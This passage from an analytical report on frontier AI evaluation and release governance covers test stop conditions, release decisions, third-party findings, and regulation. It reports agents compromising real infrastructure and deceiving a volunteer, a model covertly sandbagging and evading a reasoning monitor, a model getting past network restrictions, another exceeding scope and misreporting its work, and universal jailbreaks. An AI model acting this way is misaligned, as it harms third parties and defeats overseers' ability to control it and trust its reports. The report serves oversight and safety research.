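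These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a small risk per run can be too high. Evaluators often repeat a cyber task hundreds or thousands of times, so they need to add up the risk across all the runs. A developer should also count other people's losses in full. The volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a test, unlike the participants in Active Site's trial, which an ethics board had also reviewed.

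Some precautions may reduce realism only slightly. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same cyber evaluation more than a hundredfold. Before adopting such a setup, evaluators should check whether it also lowers the models' scores on permitted targets. If it doesn't, the setup makes testing safer with almost no drawback. If it does, they could still use it for most runs and keep the riskier setup for a few closely supervised runs in a sealed environment.

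Live monitoring can also affect the result, because a run that the monitor ends early has no obvious score. Counting it as a failure would make the model look less capable. The protocol should specify in advance how to treat such runs, and the report should include how many there were.

### Conditions for starting and stopping a test

The incidents suggest a set of conditions to meet before an agent evaluation begins:

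1. **Authorised targets.** The prompt states which systems, actions and networks are in scope and which aren't. Anthropic advises giving limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, the model may take a real system for part of the exercise. Somebody should also check that no fictional target shares a name with a real one.
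2. **Tested isolation.** Evaluators check the sandbox before every evaluation. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
3. **A solvable task.** Someone confirms that the model can complete the task by permitted means.
4. **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and can end the run.
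5. **A named person who can stop the test.** This person needs no one's permission and has a deputy, so that someone is on duty whenever agents are running. The unsanctioned activity at AISI began on a Saturday, and the security alert came on the following Tuesday.
6. **An incident plan.** It says who isolates the machines, cancels stolen credentials, preserves the records and contacts the people affected.

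For laboratory work, the equivalents include ethics and biosafety approval, a harmless surrogate, trained participants, and a supervisor who can halt the session.

A single run should stop as soon as the agent acts outside its scope or finds a connection that shouldn't exist. Every run on the same infrastructure should stop if the isolation fails, the monitoring goes down, agents in separate runs begin to communicate, or nobody can explain a severe alert within the time allowed.

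After a halt, testing should restart only when the team understands the cause and someone who isn't responsible for finishing the evaluation on time has approved it. In early July, OpenAI repaired the service that had failed and resumed testing before its responders understood what the agents had been doing. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its training, where human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anyone who dismisses a warning should therefore have to record the reason.

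The people affected need to be told quickly, because they may have to change passwords or check their systems for damage. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The first incident had gone undetected for much longer, roughly three months according to the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. In a letter to the company, the office also wrote that there was no indication Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic found them by searching its own records, but only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

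Evaluators also owe the public an account of any incident, which can conflict with the victims' privacy. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript, and said it couldn't yet release more without putting the affected organisations at risk. It planned to give METR access to all the transcripts for an independent review. The victim of a break-in usually knows better than the developer which details are still dangerous, so the incident plan should let victims propose redactions and let an outside reviewer decide on them.

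## How have results been turned into decisions?

Developers have usually responded to a worrying capability result by adding safeguards or limiting access, and have seldom cancelled a release because of one. The best-known cases since 2025 are these:

| Model | What the developer concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It could no longer rule out serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Released it with stricter protections |
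| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | It had no definite proof of dangerous help to novices in biology, but treated the system as High | Released it with the safeguards for High |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's hacking skills made general release too risky | Gave access only to selected organisations |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Ordinary users shouldn't get the most dangerous hacking help | Released it to the public, with that help reserved for vetted users |
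| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | High for cybersecurity, and for biology and chemistry | Began with a small group of partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry | Released it in phases, with its strongest cyber functions limited to a few testers |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | It reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), but not the one for novel weapons (CB-2) | Released it |
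| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, High for AI self-improvement | Released it, with the version that refuses fewest cyber requests kept for a separately approved group |

The first two decisions were precautions. Anthropic had shown that earlier models fell below its threshold. It could no longer show this for Claude Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold either. OpenAI reasoned the same way about ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies aimed their extra filters at a narrow set of dangerous requests, so a false alarm would have inconvenienced few users. The decision rule supports acting on weak evidence when a precaution causes so little inconvenience.

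Withholding Mythos Preview had a much larger downside, because ordinary users lost access to the whole model. Anthropic restricted who could use it, while OpenAI let everyone use GPT-5.5 and restricted what they could do with it. Restricting access depends on vetting and security, and Transformer argued that a leak involving Mythos that week cast doubt on Anthropic's. Restricting uses depends on filters that must withstand bypass attempts by anyone who opens an account.

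GPT-5.6 is the only case in the table where an outside body is known to have changed the release plan. OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it first released the models to trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI could presumably have refused the request.

### GPT-6 Astra, from scores to safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the biology rating in detail. The High threshold concerns help to novices, and OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of novices' main bottlenecks. It therefore gave Astra four sets of troubleshooting questions and compared the scores with pass marks based on experts' answers.

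| Questions | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology troubleshooting, from SecureBio | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four tests if refusals count as successes, and two if they count as failures. The difference comes from the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 questions. Astra got 38 right and refused, or didn't fully answer, another 16. It needed 48 (80%) to pass. If it had answered those 16 as well as it answered the rest, it would have scored about 86%, so OpenAI's choice to count refusals as successes probably gave the right result. Testing a version without refusals would have made this estimate unnecessary, and OpenAI did use one for its tests of the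 Critical threshold.

These scores justify a precaution, but they don't show that a novice could make a weapon. The pass marks come from experts, and two of the three tests that Astra passed may now be too easy to distinguish between leading models. OpenAI accepts that laboratory trials could eventually change the rating.

OpenAI's other conclusion, that Astra is below Critical in biology, needs stronger evidence because it lets the company do less. Anthropic faced the same problem when it placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2. OpenAI replaced two of its three earlier tests of biological design and added a fourth, and Astra fell short of the pass mark on all four. OpenAI published scores on the retired tests a final time, which helps readers check that it didn't drop them because the results were unwelcome. But it also expects to revise its methods and thresholds. In one test, a model predicts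 how well variants of a harmless virus will assemble. The preliminary pass mark is a correlation of 0.6 between the predicted and true rankings. A simple baseline using an open model scores 0.288, and it isn't obvious why danger should begin at 0.6 rather than 0.5.

Astra's ability to hide what it can do weakens this conclusion further. OpenAI told the model to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. A clean transcript is therefore weaker evidence that a low score reflects the model's actual ability,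 although the experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instructions.

The cyber rating led to more drastic action. Before general release, OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved copies, monitored every use of the model with tools, and paused internal work that didn't comply. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. The public version helped with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

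OpenAI's framework allows a model rated Critical if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides whether they do. Once a company accepts that a model is dangerous, its decision whether to release it depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

### GPT-5.5 and the repair that nobody outside could check

OpenAI had faced that problem five months earlier with GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards as well as its hacking skills, and its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute couldn't properly test that version before the launch.

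When everyone agrees that a model has the dangerous capability, the *p* in the decision rule becomes the probability that the safeguards will fail. With a loss of 100 from a failure and 1 from needless restriction, OpenAI would have needed to be about 99% sure that the safeguards would hold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI was 90% sure the repair had worked. Its own testers would report no problem 95% of the time if it had, and 30% of the time if it hadn't, because they mostly retried known attacks. A clean report would cut the chance of failure from 10% to about 3.4%, which isn't low enough for release. Suppose the institute then searched for new attacks and would miss a bad repair 20% of the time. A second clean report would cut the chance of failure to about 0.7%, which would justify release. The missing test could therefore have changed the decision, even if OpenAI's account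 was honest.

OpenAI also monitored users' requests and banned suspicious accounts, and Transformer acknowledged that this could provide further protection. A jailbreak doesn't lead to an attack if the company notices and stops the person using it in time. The institute's result applied to safeguards that OpenAI had since replaced, and the public couldn't tell how much better the new ones were.

The simplest remedy is to reserve a period for outside testing after the last important change to the safeguards. If the developer makes another change, that period starts again. Time was also short in September, when the institute couldn't finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent, and had to make the analysis it did complete less thorough.

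### What OpenAI decided about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High for self-improvement. OpenAI described Astra as its first externally released model at that level, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached it earlier.

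PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objected that OpenAI was openly selling cyber capabilities comparable to those it had called too risky for general release two weeks earlier. This describes the model's ability fairly, but not quite what customers can do with it. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned to give the version with fewer cyber refusals only to a separately approved group. OpenAI also disclosed that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that it had adjusted what they refuse in response. Thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how well the adjusted safeguards work, as it did with GPT-5.5.

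The biology results conflicted. According to thezvi's summary, the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold and a little better overall on those for the Critical threshold. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. The evaluators may also have measured different skills or put different amounts of effort into elicitation.

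A developer should decide how it will handle conflicting results before they arrive. It could act on the most worrying credible result until somebody explains why the others are lower. If it averages the results instead, several weak tests can obscure the result of one good test. OpenAI has begun preparing for the Critical threshold in biology by developing four detailed scenarios, which is a sensible response to this much uncertainty.

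### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) systematically attempts to answer this question. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 described a credible hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks, in an identifiable model or company. Of those 211, 179 met the paper's criteria for significant risk.

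They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored, because a developer might fix a flaw quietly, credit its own staff, or keep the details secret so that attackers can't use them. But quiet repairs would have to be very common to make the result reassuring. If companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154, 43% of the significant findings would still have gone unanswered. Bringing that figure below 10% would require them to have dealt with about nine in ten.

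The count could also be too high, because the definition requires a documented fix but no evidence that the fix works. A company's statement that it had repaired a flaw could count even if nobody outside the company had checked. Evaluators could reduce both errors by asking developers for a written reply to each serious finding and then repeating the test. A developer with a good reason for secrecy could give the details to a government institute and say publicly only that it had responded.

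### Who can overrule management?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. Such arrangements are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The policies were often unclear about who made the final decision or could veto it.

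Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Someone in either role can ask awkward questions without having a stake in the product's success. The policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company had kept its promise.

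SaferAI graded what companies had written rather than what they did, and the scoring involved judgement. It based its criteria on a risk-management framework that some of its own researchers had helped to write, so the low scores partly measure how far companies are from SaferAI's idea of good practice. A comparison within the industry is harder to dismiss, because a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

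OpenAI has since added more points at which someone could stop a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides development into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. Reviewing a model before staff use it is a clear improvement, because the incidents of 2026 showed that a model can cause harm long before release. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so an outsider can't tell when a review is compulsory.

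Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, describes the arrangement as a private company "grading its own homework". He argues that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should have the final say when a mistake could harm everyone else, though he doesn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

Developers can point to models they have held back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past network restrictions, according to the Chinese news site ITHome (2026). These decisions delayed products during a close race with Anthropic, which is evidence that OpenAI doesn't pass every model.

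OpenAI has also called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such standards would make it easier to compare different companies' tests, though someone other than the developer would still have to apply them.

The replies answer the charge that developers always approve their own models, but not Hashim's argument about who should decide. OpenAI chose when to stop, on what grounds, and when to start again. GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed over its behaviour rather than a capability threshold, so the delay is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a profitable model crossed a threshold and the safeguards were only probably good enough. Developers can keep running most of the tests, since they know the models best. The case for outside authority is strongest for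 the final decision on whether the safeguards are adequate.

### Commitments that change, and what the law adds

Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But the new condition removes the pledge in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. SaferAI had already warned that if several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they could weaken their standards together.

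SaferAI also found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. A company could address this by listing and explaining the changes in each new version, and stating whether any model then in development would have failed under the old rules. That statement would be the most useful for telling whether the company had moved a threshold to let a model through.

The law now makes some of these promises harder to abandon quietly. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they meet their legal duties by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, and they also report on individual models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment to consider at least every six months whether the reports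 on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if connecting the model to new tools or services increases the risk.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though SaferAI points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is harder to show that a company broke a promise to pause "if appropriate" than a promise to pause at a score of 80. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

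OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to the European and Californian rules and uses it alongside its Preparedness Framework. The two can define catastrophic risk differently, and only the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It also covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the law appears to have brought a related danger back into OpenAI's formal risk assessment.

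These laws mostly govern what developers must write down, publish and report. Developers still choose most of the thresholds, judge whether the evidence is good enough and decide whether to release the model. A regulator can ask whether a company followed its framework, but following it doesn't show that the framework is strong enough.

### A decision record that someone else can check

A system card describes a model and its tests, often over hundreds of pages. A decision record is much shorter and connects one claim to one action. The example below is for an invented model that a developer has tested in a laboratory trial with 100 novices in each group.

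| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | This version of the model can't get a novice past the bottleneck step |
| Threshold | 15% of novices succeed with the model's help, a level set before the trial |
| Evidence | 4 of 100 succeeded with the model and 3 of 100 with the internet alone |
| Uncertainty | The true rate with the model could plausibly be as high as 10% |
| Dissent | One expert thinks that people with more practice would do twice as well, and would change her mind if a better-trained group did not |
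| Action | Release to vetted laboratories only, while a better-trained group attempts the task |
| Decider | The person who approved the release, and any advice that this person rejected |
| Expiry | Five months after the trial |
| Triggers for retesting | Further training, new tools, a serious jailbreak, or a new technique that improves similar models |

The expert's dissent changes the decision. Without it, the upper limit of 10% is below the threshold, and the developer could release the model to everyone. If the expert is right, the upper limit is about 20%, so a limited release makes sense until the second trial's results are in. A reader who disagrees can see which entry to dispute.

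The expiry date depends on the gap between the upper limit and the threshold. If better tools have been raising success rates by about one percentage point a month, a five-point gap closes in five months, so a review every six months would come slightly too late. A developer that can't estimate the rate of improvement should choose a short period and extend it only after a new test.

STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers much of the evidence such a record needs. Under the standard, developers should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, and how they elicited the model's best performance. They should also report the results, suitable human baselines, and how the results led to the conclusion. The Astra card does several of these things well. For example, it gives the number of questions in each High-level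 biology test, the source of each pass mark, and the scores before and after the adjustment for refusals.

A developer could report a test well, following STREAM closely, and still not reveal that its advisers had opposed the release or when the result would go out of date. The developer also has to state which version of the model the record covers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4, for instance, covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version. Safeguards need a separate record, with a claim, a threshold and an expiry date, because most of the release decisions of 2026 depended on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would publish Safeguards Reports alongside its reports on capabilities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

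Developers should correct a record openly when they find a mistake. OpenAI's log for the Astra card has six dated entries from its first four weeks, including one that corrects health scores from a misconfigured test. If a correction affects a dangerous capability, developers should also state in the log whether the old decision still stands. They should name in the record the person who watches for the triggers, and give that person the authority to restrict the model during a new test.
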